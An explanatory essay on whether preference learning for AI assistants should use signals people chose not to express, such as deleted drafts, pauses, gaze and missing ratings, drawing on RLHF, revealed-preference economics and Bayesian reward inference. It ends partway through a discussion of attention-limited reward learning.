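# Should preference learning use signals people chose not to express?

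## Which signals are in dispute, and how preference learning would use them

Preference learning means fitting a model of what people want to data about what they choose, say or do. Some of this data is expressed preference, which people deliberately communicate to the system through actions such as requests, ratings or corrections. The rest is implicit signals, which are behaviour that reveals something about a preference but was not meant as feedback. Search engines and recommender systems have used implicit signals, mostly clicks, for decades. People disagree about how far to go in using them, most sharply when someone could have told the system something but chose not to.

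Suppose someone types "should I quit my job?" into a chat assistant, pauses, deletes the question without sending it, and asks for help with a CV instead. The assistant's software has recorded all of this, but the person sent only the CV request. A system that learned from the pause and the deleted question might add career advice to its reply, or store a guess that this user is unhappy at work, and the guess might well be right.

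This kind of recording needs only ordinary web technology. A script can attach an event listener (code that runs whenever a key goes down) to a text box and pass on each keystroke before the user submits anything. In *Every Keystroke You Make*, Munir, Demir and colleagues (2025) crawled a sample of 15,000 sites from the top million and found third-party listeners for intercepting keystrokes on 38.52% of them. The intercepted text went to a third party's server on at least 3.18% of the sites. Some of this text was email addresses that people had typed into a form but never submitted, and marketers then used them. These figures cover websites and third-party trackers, so they don't show how many chat assistants keep drafts. But the company behind an assistant would not need a third-party tracker, since it owns the text box.

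### Four kinds of signal

By-products are signals people give off without meaning to, such as where they look, how they move the mouse and how long they pause. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of them by having 59 crowd workers put questions to language models while a website logged mouse position and, through each worker's own webcam, gaze position about every tenth of a second. The data partly reflect page layout. On long answers the mouse followed the eyes closely because readers had to move it over the text box to scroll, but on short answers the two were only weakly related. A mouse resting on a paragraph may therefore reflect interest, or only the need to scroll. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with clicks in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*. Most recommender systems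 treat a click on a recommended video as a success, even if the person watches for a while and realises it is not what they wanted.

A retraction takes back something already typed, chosen or sent. Examples are the deleted question and the undone edit, where a programmer lets an AI tool change some code and later removes the change. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the makers of the coding tool Cursor train their model Composer on the behaviour of live users, with a new version as often as every five hours. The reported results include how often the model's edits persist in the user's code.

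Another signal is silence, when the system offers a way to respond and the person does not take it. Usually this means not pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which is normal, since Chang and colleagues cite a figure of only 1–3% of users giving such ratings. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark *UXBench* from the logs of a large Chinese assistant, suggest that people don't press the button because it does almost nothing to help them finish the task. This is probably right for most people, but others deliberately stop giving feedback. Several people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) gave up easily, and one would offer no more feedback once the assistant "gets basic things wrong more than twice".

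The last kind of signal is a remark made for another purpose. A user who rephrases a question wants a better answer and isn't trying to grade the previous one. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, nonetheless count rephrasing as negative feedback, along with follow-ups that point out an error, with or without a correction, and requests for something the answer left out, such as a plot's y-axis label. Such signals are attractive because there are so many of them. In 40,000 sessions, Hong and colleagues found 4,773 rephrasings and 10,337 plain repeats, but only 65 explicit dislikes. They also concede that what users do with an answer is ambiguous, because someone who shares it may be pleased with it or may be about to complain.

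The same act can be a different kind of signal for different people. Zou and colleagues cite earlier research on users who click, like or hide items to steer the algorithm, sometimes against their actual interests. Those users mean their clicks as messages to the algorithm. The kind of signal depends on what the person was trying to do, which a log rarely shows.

### "Not expressed" and "chosen not to be expressed"

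A withheld signal is something a person could have communicated and decided not to. The question about quitting is one, because the person with the CV wrote it out and then decided not to send it. Most of what people do goes unexpressed only because they never consider communicating it, as when the same person didn't tell the assistant where they were looking.

The usual machine learning terms for feedback don't describe signals that people chose not to express. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) reports the common division into explicit feedback, which a human gives consciously, and implicit feedback, such as facial expressions or language not directed at the system. A deleted question would count as implicit, as eye movements do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) comes closer by sorting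 feedback according to intent. Pedagogical feedback aims to teach the system what to value, while literal feedback is a by-product of a person pursuing their own goal. But someone who deletes a draft may be doing neither of these and instead managing what the other party gets to know.

| Kind of signal | In the example | Does it involve a decision to withhold? |
|---|---|---|
| By-product | The pause before deleting | No, unless the person knows of the recording and tries to defeat it |
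| Retraction | The deleted question | Often, if the person took it back before sending; rarely for an undone edit |
| Silence | No rating of the CV advice | Sometimes; most people never think of rating, and a few refuse |
| Remark made for another purpose | A reworded request about the CV | No; the person sent the words, though not as a grade |

Retractions are the hardest signals to classify, because people also delete things they have no wish to hide, such as typos, clumsy phrases and bad code. People cannot decide to withhold a signal they do not know they are giving off, so a by-product becomes a withheld signal only once the user learns of the recording and acts to block it, for example by covering the webcam.

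Users may also withhold a rating for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answer. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, reports that at least two providers let a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down override a user's opt-out from training for the whole conversation. A user who knows this has a good reason not to rate even a reply they liked. A system that treated the missing rating as indifference would mistake a privacy choice for a judgment of the reply.

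### From a signal to a trained model

The standard way to train a chat assistant on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model to predict which of two outputs people prefer. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

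To collect preferences, developers show a person two outputs for the same prompt and have them pick one, because comparing answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the human preferred that answer.

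The reward model gives each output a score, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Say A scores 3 and B scores 2. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters. A single score therefore doesn't measure how much anyone likes something.

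Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The loss to minimise for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the recorded pick. With the scores above, a record that the person picked A widens the gap in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, while a record that they picked B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If A is the better output, a wrong label from a doubtful signal therefore changes the scores almost three times as much as a right one. Random mistakes partly cancel over many pairs, but mistakes from a signal that engineers misread the same way every time do not.

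In the last step, the language model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers add a penalty for straying far from the starting model, because the reward model is only an approximation and training can otherwise favour outputs that exploit its errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference copy of the model.

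Preference learning usually uses unexpressed signals to set the label, which records which output won. Chang and colleagues asked workers which of two answers they preferred, trained a classifier to predict the stated preference from mouse and gaze data, and used its predictions to pick winners and losers for DPO. Jackson and colleagues convert user behaviour directly into reward. Liu, Zhang and Choi also use the content of a user's complaint, by having a stronger model rewrite the answer in response and then training on the rewrite.

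The deleted question fits none of these very well, because it does not compare two outputs. An engineer would have to construct the comparison. For example, output A might bring up leaving the job, while output B sticks to the CV. The person may have deleted the question because they thought it over and preferred B, or they may have wanted A but felt embarrassed or unsure who might read it. The Bradley-Terry formula works equally well with either label. To choose one, the engineer needs a theory of why people delete things, perhaps with a probability on each reading, and the training procedure does not supply it. Lambert has a related worry that developers may adopt proxies such as page view time, closing a tab or repeating a question without examining how the measure interacts with the setting it came from once a model trained on it is back in use.

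### Evidence and permission

The evidential question is whether a signal is reliable evidence of what a person wants. The permission question is whether a system may use that signal, however informative it is. The two are easy to confuse, and people often answer both by saying that the signal makes the model more accurate, which answers only the evidential question.

If people who type and delete "should I quit my job?" nearly always want to leave, the assistant could confidently infer that from the deleted question. But the person decided not to raise it, possibly because their employer pays for the account, and the inference would reveal what they meant to keep from the system. If anything, permission matters more when the evidence is good, because a random guess wouldn't reveal anything private. Permission also doesn't make a signal good evidence. The person might have ticked a box that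 lets the company learn from drafts, and the deleted question might still be worthless as evidence because they typed it idly after reading an article about burnout.

The law can separate them as well. California's wiretapping statute, as Munir and colleagues describe it, forbids a third party to read a communication in transit without the consent of everyone involved. The test is consent, and it makes no difference how much the eavesdropper learned. (Whether any particular tracker breaks the statute is a matter they leave to the courts.)

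Researchers tend to ask for permission. The workers in the gaze study agreed to be recorded, and the logs behind *UXBench* came from users who had joined an opt-in programme. Researchers should ask, but because they did, the results bear only on the evidential question. The results may also come from people with less to withhold than most, because anyone anxious about being watched could decline.

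Four positions compete over these questions:

- Many economists hold that only choices are evidence of preference, so that what someone picks when other options are available counts and a pause or an abandoned draft does not.
- Some machine-learning researchers hold that all behaviour is evidence, deletions included, provided the system has a good enough model of what caused it.
- Some behavioural economists hold that only choices made under good conditions should count, because a default or the order of the options can change what people choose without changing what is good for them.
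- Privacy theorists of one school hold that a system should respect the decision to withhold, and should leave the deleted question alone even if it is excellent evidence.

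## The view that only choices count as evidence of preference

Economists who accept only choices as evidence rely on revealed preference, the ranking of options inferred from what a person chooses when other options are available. On this view, the CV request counts as evidence because the person sent it when they could have sent something else.

The method began as a way to avoid relying on utility, the satisfaction a buyer gets from goods, which nobody could measure. Economists had used utility to explain purchases, and later used the rates at which a buyer would swap one good for another. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson complained that even the most modern work still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and proposed starting from the purchases themselves.

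### What a choice reveals

The economist observes the options a person had and the one they chose. A shopper's options are all the baskets of goods within their budget. If the shopper buys basket X when they could have afforded basket Y, the economist infers that they prefer X to Y.

Inferring preferences from choices works only if people choose consistently. Under the condition economists call the weak axiom, someone who picks X when Y is available never picks Y when X is available. Suppose a shopper spends £10 a week on coffee and tea. In the first week coffee costs £2 and tea £1, and they buy four coffees and two teas. In the second week the prices swap, and they buy two coffees and four teas. The second basket would have cost £8 in the first week, so choosing the first basket revealed a preference for it. But the first basket would also have cost £8 in the second week, when they chose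 the second, so no strict ranking of the two baskets fits both choices.

The condition is simpler when a person picks a single option from a set. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, define it as independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that someone who picks an option from a large set also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it. In symbols, with c(B) for the option chosen from set B, if c(B) is in A and A is a subset of B, then c(A) = c(B). Choices fit a ranking if and only if they satisfy this condition.

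Suppose an assistant drafts a short, a detailed and a funny summary for a CV. A user picks the short one from all three, but picks the detailed one when offered only the short and the detailed. The user didn't pick the funny version, so removing it should not have changed the choice. Because it did, an economist can't say which of the other two the user prefers. The condition rules out most possible patterns of choice. Three options allow 24 patterns (two possible picks from each of the three pairs and three from the full set, or 2 × 2 × 2 × 3), and only six of them fit a ranking.

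### Why a pause would add nothing

In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend the restriction to choices against colleagues who wanted to bring in psychology and brain scans. They argue that economists want to explain choices, and that "utility" in standard theory is only a compact description of what someone would choose. In their view, a brain scan may inspire a new theory but plays no part in judging it. Economists can test any new predictions about choices by watching what people choose, and a theory that makes no such predictions adds nothing to economics.

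Their argument was about economics, but it also applies to software that learns from its users. Suppose an engineer thinks that a user who pauses for a long time before picking reply A over reply B hardly cares which they get. If so, the user will often switch to B when they see the pair again, or when A gets slightly worse, and the engineer can test this by offering the choice again and counting the switches. Suppose instead the engineer thinks the pause reveals a reluctance that would never affect any choice. It is hard to see what that claim means, or what an assistant should do about it. Likewise, knowing that a reader's eyes rested on a paragraph is useful only if it helps predict something the reader will choose, such as which reply they take.

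This is a good argument about how to test theories, but a much weaker reason to throw away the data. Even after the engineer has confirmed that long pauses predict switching, they need to see the pauses to know which users are likely to switch. Chang and colleagues used mouse and gaze data like this as a stand-in for workers' stated preferences. The argument only requires checking the signal against choices first, which seems sensible.

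Econlib (2006) grants that results from one field can't contradict another field that studies something completely different. For example, a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. If economics is only about choices, psychology can't contradict it. But that follows from defining economics narrowly, and an engineer who wants to know what a user wants doesn't have to adopt that definition.

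Gul and Pesendorfer do make a further claim that would rule out pauses as evidence. In a passage that the blog Noahpinion (2015) quotes, they write that the standard approach has no way to set the parameters of someone's preferences except by using choices. Their example is risk aversion, which they think no physiological examination could measure.

Camerer, in *The case for mindful economics*, answers this view with an experiment on ambiguity aversion, the dislike of gambles with unknown odds. Researchers scanned people's brains and estimated their ambiguity aversion from their choices for money. Those with low aversion had less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes. The researchers extrapolated to zero activity there and predicted that patients with damage to this region would have an ambiguity-aversion parameter of 0.85. The estimate from such patients' later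 choices was 0.82. The match is close, but it is one number for one group, and the researchers could interpret the scans only because they had already compared them with choices. The experiment shows that other evidence can fill in for missing choices after researchers have calibrated it on real ones.

Often there are no choices to study. As Camerer notes, a regulator deciding whether to permit a new kind of product has no data on past purchases of it. Even when choices are available, learning from them can be slow. In bargaining experiments in the 1980s, people's opening offers fell between an equal split and the offer that theory predicts for selfish players who think ahead. People may not have thought ahead, or they may have done so but cared about the other player. More experiments on choices could separate these explanations, but recording whether people look at the payoffs for later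 rounds is quicker. Camerer concedes that choices alone might eventually lead to the same conclusions, and objects mainly that relying on them would be inefficient. That objection matters more for chat assistants than for laboratory economics, because an economist can run another experiment, while an assistant's developer may have ratings from very few users.

Camerer also gives a less comfortable example, a game in which one player knows a fact and can mislead the other about it. The players' pupils widened more when they deceived more, and pupil size and gaze together helped to predict the fact from the message. Pupil size is involuntary, and here it was evidence of what the player had decided not to communicate. A rule that admits only choices would protect that player, although Gul and Pesendorfer object to such data for reasons unrelated to privacy.

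### Choices that fit the wrong ranking

Even perfectly consistent choices can mislead an observer about someone's preferences. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, piled in alphabetical order, and chooses A. An observer might conclude that this person prefers A, when in fact they ignored the contents and took the top file. More data of the same kind would reinforce the error. If the pile is always alphabetical, someone who always takes the top file always chooses the candidate who comes first in the alphabet. Their choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the observer would infer a complete and consistent ranking of the candidates by surname. Similarly, if a rater always clicked the left-hand reply and the software always put the same system's output on the left, a reward model trained on those clicks would learn to favor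 that system, whether or not the rater preferred it.

Rubinstein and Salant's remedy is to record more than the options and the choice. In their theory of choice from lists, the data include the order of the options. One of their cases is a person who takes the first satisfactory item on a list. If the record leaves out the order, this person appears to like all the satisfactory items equally. They see no reason for an observer to ignore the order when it is visible, as on a menu or a shopping site.

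Someone who counts only choices as evidence can fairly easily agree to consider the order of a list, because the order is part of the choice on offer. It is a frame, a feature of how a choice is presented that can change what people choose without changing the options. Considering a pause concedes more, because a pause is a fact about the person choosing. But the order was admitted because it is observable and helps explain the choice, and the same may be true of a pause. Camerer points out that economists, including Rubinstein, already use the time between seeing the options and choosing one to infer how deeply people think in strategic games.

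Inconsistent choices can also be informative, if the observer has the right procedure in mind. Rubinstein and Salant describe someone choosing a hotel resort who first strikes out any resort that another one beats on both stars and price, and then applies a more complicated rule to the rest. Suppose resort A has five stars and costs £200 a night, B has four stars and costs £100, and C has three stars and costs £120. Offered A and C, this person takes C. Offered all three, they strike out C, because B has more stars and costs less, and then take A over B. Adding B has changed their choice from C to A. An observer who expects a single ranking would see only a mistake, but one who knows that people strike out options in this way can infer that B eliminated C.

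A reward model would miss this. Offered two options at a time, the same person takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of scores can rank the options that way, so if each choice is recorded once, the best fit of the Bradley-Terry formula gives all three the same score. The model would then predict that this person picks at random, when they follow a definite rule. Data on pauses and gaze would not necessarily help, because the problem is the engineer's assumption about how people choose, and adding signals doesn't change that assumption.

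### Is a preference anything more than a pattern of choices?

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish behaviourism from the view that economists should use only choices as evidence, though the two often go together. Behaviourism is the view that preferences are only a way of redescribing what people do. Mentalism is the view that they are real states of mind that cause what people do. A mentalist can still accept only choices as evidence, as a physicist can believe in electrons while seeing only the tracks they leave in a cloud chamber. Dietrich and List find this restriction somewhat ad hoc but coherent, since an economist might leave the other evidence to psychologists. They think behaviourism is much harder to defend, because successful economic theories refer to preferences and beliefs, and scientists normally accept that the things their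 best theories refer to exist, unless they have an independent reason to doubt the theory.

How we define preference affects what pauses and deleted drafts can be evidence of. If a preference is only a pattern of choices, a pause can at most help predict other choices. But if a preference is a state of mind, it may cause both pauses and choices, and experiments would be needed to find out which is better evidence of it.

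Dietrich and List borrow a case from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small, the guest takes the small one. At home the guest would take the largest. These choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, but they are not irrational, because the guest is being polite. An observer could not tell from the choices alone whether the guest follows a rule of politeness, wants approval, or has unusual preferences about apples in company, but might find out by asking. The wish for the large apple is also a withheld signal, since the guest could have asked for it and decided not to. A host would be wrong to conclude that the guest disliked large apples, but even a host who guessed the truth might do better not to mention it.

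Gul and Pesendorfer define welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, in terms of choice, which leaves no gap between the two. On their definition, x is better for someone than y if they would choose x over y. Rubinstein and Salant test this with the extreme case of a person who, through some mistake or bad rule of thumb, always picks whatever makes them least happy. This person's choices fit a ranking perfectly, but the ranking is the reverse of the right one. A more ordinary case is the American visitor to London who looks left before stepping into the road, when the traffic is coming from the right. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that the strategy of crossing only when no car is coming may be unavailable to this visitor. Camerer thinks this stretches the idea of a constraint too far, since nothing stops the visitor from looking right, and he compares economists who assume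 that choices never go against preferences to an ostrich with its head in the sand.

Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, attacks the definition with a thought experiment. A black box selects x when it could have selected y. The definition implies that whatever is in the box is better off with x. If we then learned that the box contains a machine, most economists would withdraw the claim about welfare, but their reason would be something other than a choice. Observing more choices would not have settled the matter either, because someone could build a machine that reproduces any finite record of human choices.

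One might reply that machines with consistent choices have welfare too. Schipper proves that no procedure can decide for every program whether its choices fit a ranking. The proof relies on Turing's result on the halting problem, which is that no procedure can tell for every program and input whether the program will ever stop. For any program P, one can build another that first runs P and then, only if P stops, chooses consistently from whatever options it gets. The new program makes consistent choices exactly when P stops, so a procedure that tested for consistency would also test for stopping, which is impossible.

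Schipper also proves that the result no longer holds with a time limit, because one can run the program on each of a finite number of menus until the deadline and check its choices. But the theory of choice doesn't specify a deadline, and a program can choose consistently under a long deadline and fail to do so under a short one. To set a reasonable deadline, an economist would need a theory of how the chooser decides, which the restriction to choices was supposed to make unnecessary.

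The theorem probably doesn't matter for preference learning, where menus are short and nobody waits forever, but the need for a deadline does. A missing rating becomes a choice not to rate only when an engineer decides that the user has had enough time. The black box also has a practical counterpart, since some of an assistant's "users" may be scripts. A script that always clicks the same option makes consistent choices, so an engineer who wanted to remove it would look at other evidence, such as how fast it clicks.

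### Typing and deleting are both choices

Someone who typed "should I quit my job?" and then deleted it chose both to type the question and to delete it rather than send it. A rule that only choices count therefore counts the deleted draft as evidence, though it seemed to exclude it, and doesn't settle whether the typing or the deleting reveals what the person wants.

A later choice is not always better than an earlier one, even though the person has had longer to think, and Gul and Pesendorfer's own work on temptation depends on this. In an example of theirs that Schipper quotes, someone prefers in the morning to have a vegetarian lunch but craves a hamburger by lunchtime, and so may pick a vegetarian restaurant to keep the hamburger off the menu. In *Harmful Addiction*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) call consumption compulsive if it differs from what the person would have chosen had they been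 able to commit in advance.

The same test could apply to the deleted question. Deleting it was a loss of nerve if the person would have committed in advance to asking it, and typing it was the lapse if they would have committed to keeping quiet. This is a reasonable test, but assistants do not normally offer people such a commitment, so there is no record of what people would choose. An engineer would have to guess, and the obvious clues are how long the person paused and how often they have typed and deleted the same thing before. Some of that is evidence that the restriction to choices was meant to exclude.

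A more careful answer is to read each choice narrowly. Deleting the question shows that the person preferred not to send it, at that moment and given their beliefs about who might read it. It doesn't show that they would rather keep the job than leave, because leaving was not an option in the text box. Typing the question shows even less if the person thought nobody sees drafts. On this reading, the choice-only view implies, probably correctly, that the deletion is evidence about what the person wants to communicate and very little evidence about what they want for their career.

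But to get this answer, the engineer has to know what the person thought the options were. If the person knows that the company keeps drafts, typing is already a way of telling it something. Rubinstein and Salant argue more generally that economists cannot avoid mental entities, including how a person perceives the options. The choice-only view can therefore handle deleted drafts, but only by relying on facts about what people think, which it was meant to avoid.

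By-products raise the same problem. Someone who pauses could have answered at once, and someone who looks at one paragraph could have looked at another, so in a loose sense these are choices too. *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics* contains a related complaint that Gul and Pesendorfer arbitrarily treat some variables in how people process a decision, but not others, as unimportant to economics. To use the view to sort signals, its defenders need to explain what makes one act a choice and another merely behaviour.

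### What a choice costs

The most promising explanation of why only choices would count is that choosing one option usually means giving up another. Someone who spends money on X, for example, has less left for Y. People give up almost nothing when they pause or glance at something, so they have little reason to make either match what they want. A long pause could come from a user who is agonising over the answer or from one who has gone to make tea.

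Considering what the person gave up also helps with the deleted question. Typing it took a few seconds, while deleting it meant giving up whatever answer they would have received. The deletion therefore has the better claim to be a choice in the economist's sense, though it reveals only a preference about sending.

By this standard, much of the data used to train chat assistants is weaker evidence than it looks. A paid rater who picks reply A over reply B has no use for either reply and usually loses little by picking carelessly. The record resembles a revealed preference because it shows the options and the one chosen, but the rater gave up nothing to produce it. Jackson and colleagues track whether edits made by an AI tool persist at Cursor. Keeping an edit is closer to what economists mean by a choice, because the programmer has to use the resulting code. However, some programmers will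 have kept an edit only because they haven't yet found a bug in it.

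## The view that all behaviour is evidence if its causes are modelled

Some machine-learning researchers count all behaviour as evidence of what people want. On their view, a pause, a glance or a deleted draft is evidence whenever it is more likely under one preference than under another. They therefore don't have to explain what separates a choice from mere behaviour, as economists who count only choices do.

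The argument rests on Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new data. Suppose half of an assistant's users want short answers and half want long ones. Of those who want short answers, 60% scroll straight to the end of a long one, compared with 20% of the others. A user who scrolls straight to the end has a 75% chance of wanting short answers (0.6 divided by 0.6 + 0.2). The calculation is the same even though the user didn't mean anything by scrolling and gave up nothing to do it. An engineer who discards the scrolling data is left with the original 50% estimate, and will give more people answers of the wrong length.

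The arithmetic is hard to fault. If the engineer has the right numbers, even a worthless signal does no harm, because behaviour that is equally likely under every preference leaves the probabilities unchanged. But numbers like the 60% and the 20% are difficult to estimate.

### One formula for many kinds of behaviour

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a general way to get such numbers. They treat each piece of behaviour as a choice, often an unconscious one, from a set of things the person could have done. Their examples are mostly robots. An engineer has to specify the options and what the robot would end up doing under each. If r(c) is the reward the person can expect from option c, meaning how much they want what the robot would then do, the probability that they pick c is

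P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / (the sum of exp(β × r) over all the options)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 they pick at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the best. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential by supposing that an observer knows only how far, on average, a person falls short of the best available reward. The exponential is then the distribution that adds no further assumptions. This makes it a sensible default for an observer who knows nothing else, but it doesn't show that people's mistakes follow it.

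A correction is a fairly easy case. Suppose someone pushes a moving robot arm further from a table. The options are all the pushes they could have given, and each push smoothly bends the planned path to pass through the arm's new position. Because the person chose this push over the others, the robot can learn how much they care about distance from the table and stay further away next time too.

A person who can switch a robot off chooses between pressing the switch and doing nothing. If they press it, the robot stays where it is. Otherwise, it finishes its plan. With β = 1, the person presses the switch 95% of the time if finishing would be worse than stopping by 3 units of reward, and 27% of the time if finishing would be better by 1 unit. Pressing is therefore about 3.5 times as likely when the plan is bad.

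Silence also fits the formula, as the option of doing nothing. With the same numbers, the person leaves the switch alone 73% of the time when the plan is good and only 5% of the time when it is bad, so silence is about 15 times as likely when the plan is good. In this example, silence is stronger evidence than pressing the switch, provided the person was watching and knew where the switch was.

The framework even covers the state of a room. The options are the states the room could be in, and each corresponds to the things people might have done to produce it. If a carpet lies across the shortest route and nobody has trodden on it, people have probably been walking round it, and the robot should do the same. The robot can infer this even though nobody was trying to tell it anything and it never saw them walk. Researchers still use this framework. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment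 Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it to model demonstrations and the off switch.

### Feedback people could have given

When someone can respond in several ways, the response they choose is also evidence of their preferences. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a grid with patches of lava to reach a goal. A simulated person could correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so the person switched the robot off. A robot that considered the unused corrections became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, the person corrected the path instead of switching the robot off, which was evidence that they cared about the robot reaching the goal.

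Robots that reasoned in this way did better on new maps, but only if the person had chosen the type of feedback sensibly. When the simulated person chose it at random, robots that assumed a sensible choice made large errors, and Jeon and colleagues advise dropping the assumption for such people. Many users of chat assistants are probably closer to the random case. Hong and colleagues suggested that people ignore rating buttons because pressing them does little to help with the task. If so, an engineer who reads much into a user's decision to rephrase a question rather than press thumbs-down is making the same mistake as the robots that assumed a sensible choice.

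Refusing every option can be more informative. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds an "outside option" to the usual comparison, so that a rater can reject all the replies, and fixes the score of rejection at 0. If one pair of replies scores 3 and 2 and another scores −1 and −2, ordinary comparisons give the same result for both pairs, because they depend only on the difference in scores. With the outside option, raters would reject both replies about 4% of the time for the first pair and 67% for the second. The refusals therefore show whether a reply is good enough. But the rater has a button for refusing, so the refusal is an expressed preference.

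### The deleted question under Bayes' rule

It is less clear why someone typed "should I quit my job?" and then deleted it. Suppose an engineer considers three explanations: the person wants help but is ashamed to ask, has changed their mind about wanting it, or typed the question by mistake, perhaps in the wrong window. The engineer starts with a probability for each explanation and guesses how often people in each situation would delete the question.

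| Explanation | Belief before | Chance of deleting (first guess) | Belief after | Chance of deleting (second guess) | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants help but is ashamed | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Changed their mind | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| Typing slip | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.9 | 0.21 |

The engineer gets the first set of results by multiplying each starting belief by the chance of deletion, which gives 0.12, 0.40 and 0.18, and then dividing each product by their total, 0.70. The belief that the person wants help becomes 0.12/0.70, or about 0.17. On this guess, the deletion is evidence against the person wanting help, because most ashamed people would have sent the question. In the second guess, ashamed people nearly always delete, so the deletion is weak evidence that the person wants help. The belief that they want help rises only if ashamed people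 delete more often than everyone else does on average, which here is 83% of the time.

The engineer could rule out one of these guesses by counting deletions, since the first implies that 70% of people who type the question delete it and the second implies 85%. But the count could not distinguish the first guess from a third, in which ashamed people delete 90% of the time and people who change their minds delete only half the time, otherwise leaving the draft in the box. With slips still deleted 90% of the time, the overall rate is again 70%, but the probability that this person wants help is 0.39, compared with 0.17 under the first guess.

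Repetition can make the inference worse. Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of behaviour by multiplying their probabilities, which is correct if each is independent of the others once the preference is known. If the person types and deletes the question on three evenings, multiplying under the first guess lowers the estimated probability that they want help to about 0.05. Intuitively, it should rise, since someone who keeps coming back to a question probably cares about it. The error arises because only the deleting is modelled, although the typing is also evidence. Someone who changed their mind on Monday has little reason to type the question again on Tuesday, and few people make the same slip three times.

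An engineer could also use the length of the pause as evidence, with the drift-diffusion model, which relates response time to how strongly someone prefers one option. But that would require also guessing how long ashamed people pause.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

The deleted question is a small case of a general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function, which is what they want, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They show that even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation couldn't work out what the person wants, because any reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a planner that produces it whatever the person wants.

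Someone who deletes a question about their job might want to keep quiet about it and be good at getting what they want. They might instead want to discuss it but always do whatever most frustrates their own wishes. In general, reversing both a person's wants and their planner, the process that turns wants into actions, leaves their behaviour the same.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that the rule fails here. Some absurd explanations are very short, such as that the person wants nothing and simply acts this way, or that they want to perform exactly the acts they perform. Either needs little more than a program for the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation also has to specify the person's biases in detail.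 In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and seemingly more so for chocolate than for wine. A realistic explanation would have to include the size of these effects.

This part of the argument is weaker than the one-line proof because it doesn't show that the realistic explanation is longer than the absurd ones. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that produces it might well work through something like real wants and biases. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because they start from that program and add to it. The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss, because it adds only a couple of minus signs, and which version is shorter could depend on the programming language.

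Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example from poker. Alice holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may have called because she wants money and worked out from the cards that she would probably win, or because she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by losing, and judged from his confidence that he had the better hand. Seeing how she decided would help to distinguish these explanations, which is a reason to record more than choices. If her eyes stayed on the cards, the first explanation seems more likely, but that inference also relies on an assumption about what looking at the cards means.

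The result applies equally to the choice-only view, because inferring a preference directly from a choice assumes a planner that makes no mistakes. An assistant can still predict behaviour, such as the next click, without separating what the user wants from the user's mistakes. But if it brings up leaving the job when the user has not, it is relying on a theory about what the user wants.

### The same problem in ordinary comparisons

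The difficulty also affects the paired comparisons that developers use to train reward models. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, starts from the fact that raters have limited attention, and models their picks as

log odds of picking A = default + attention × (true value of A − true value of B)

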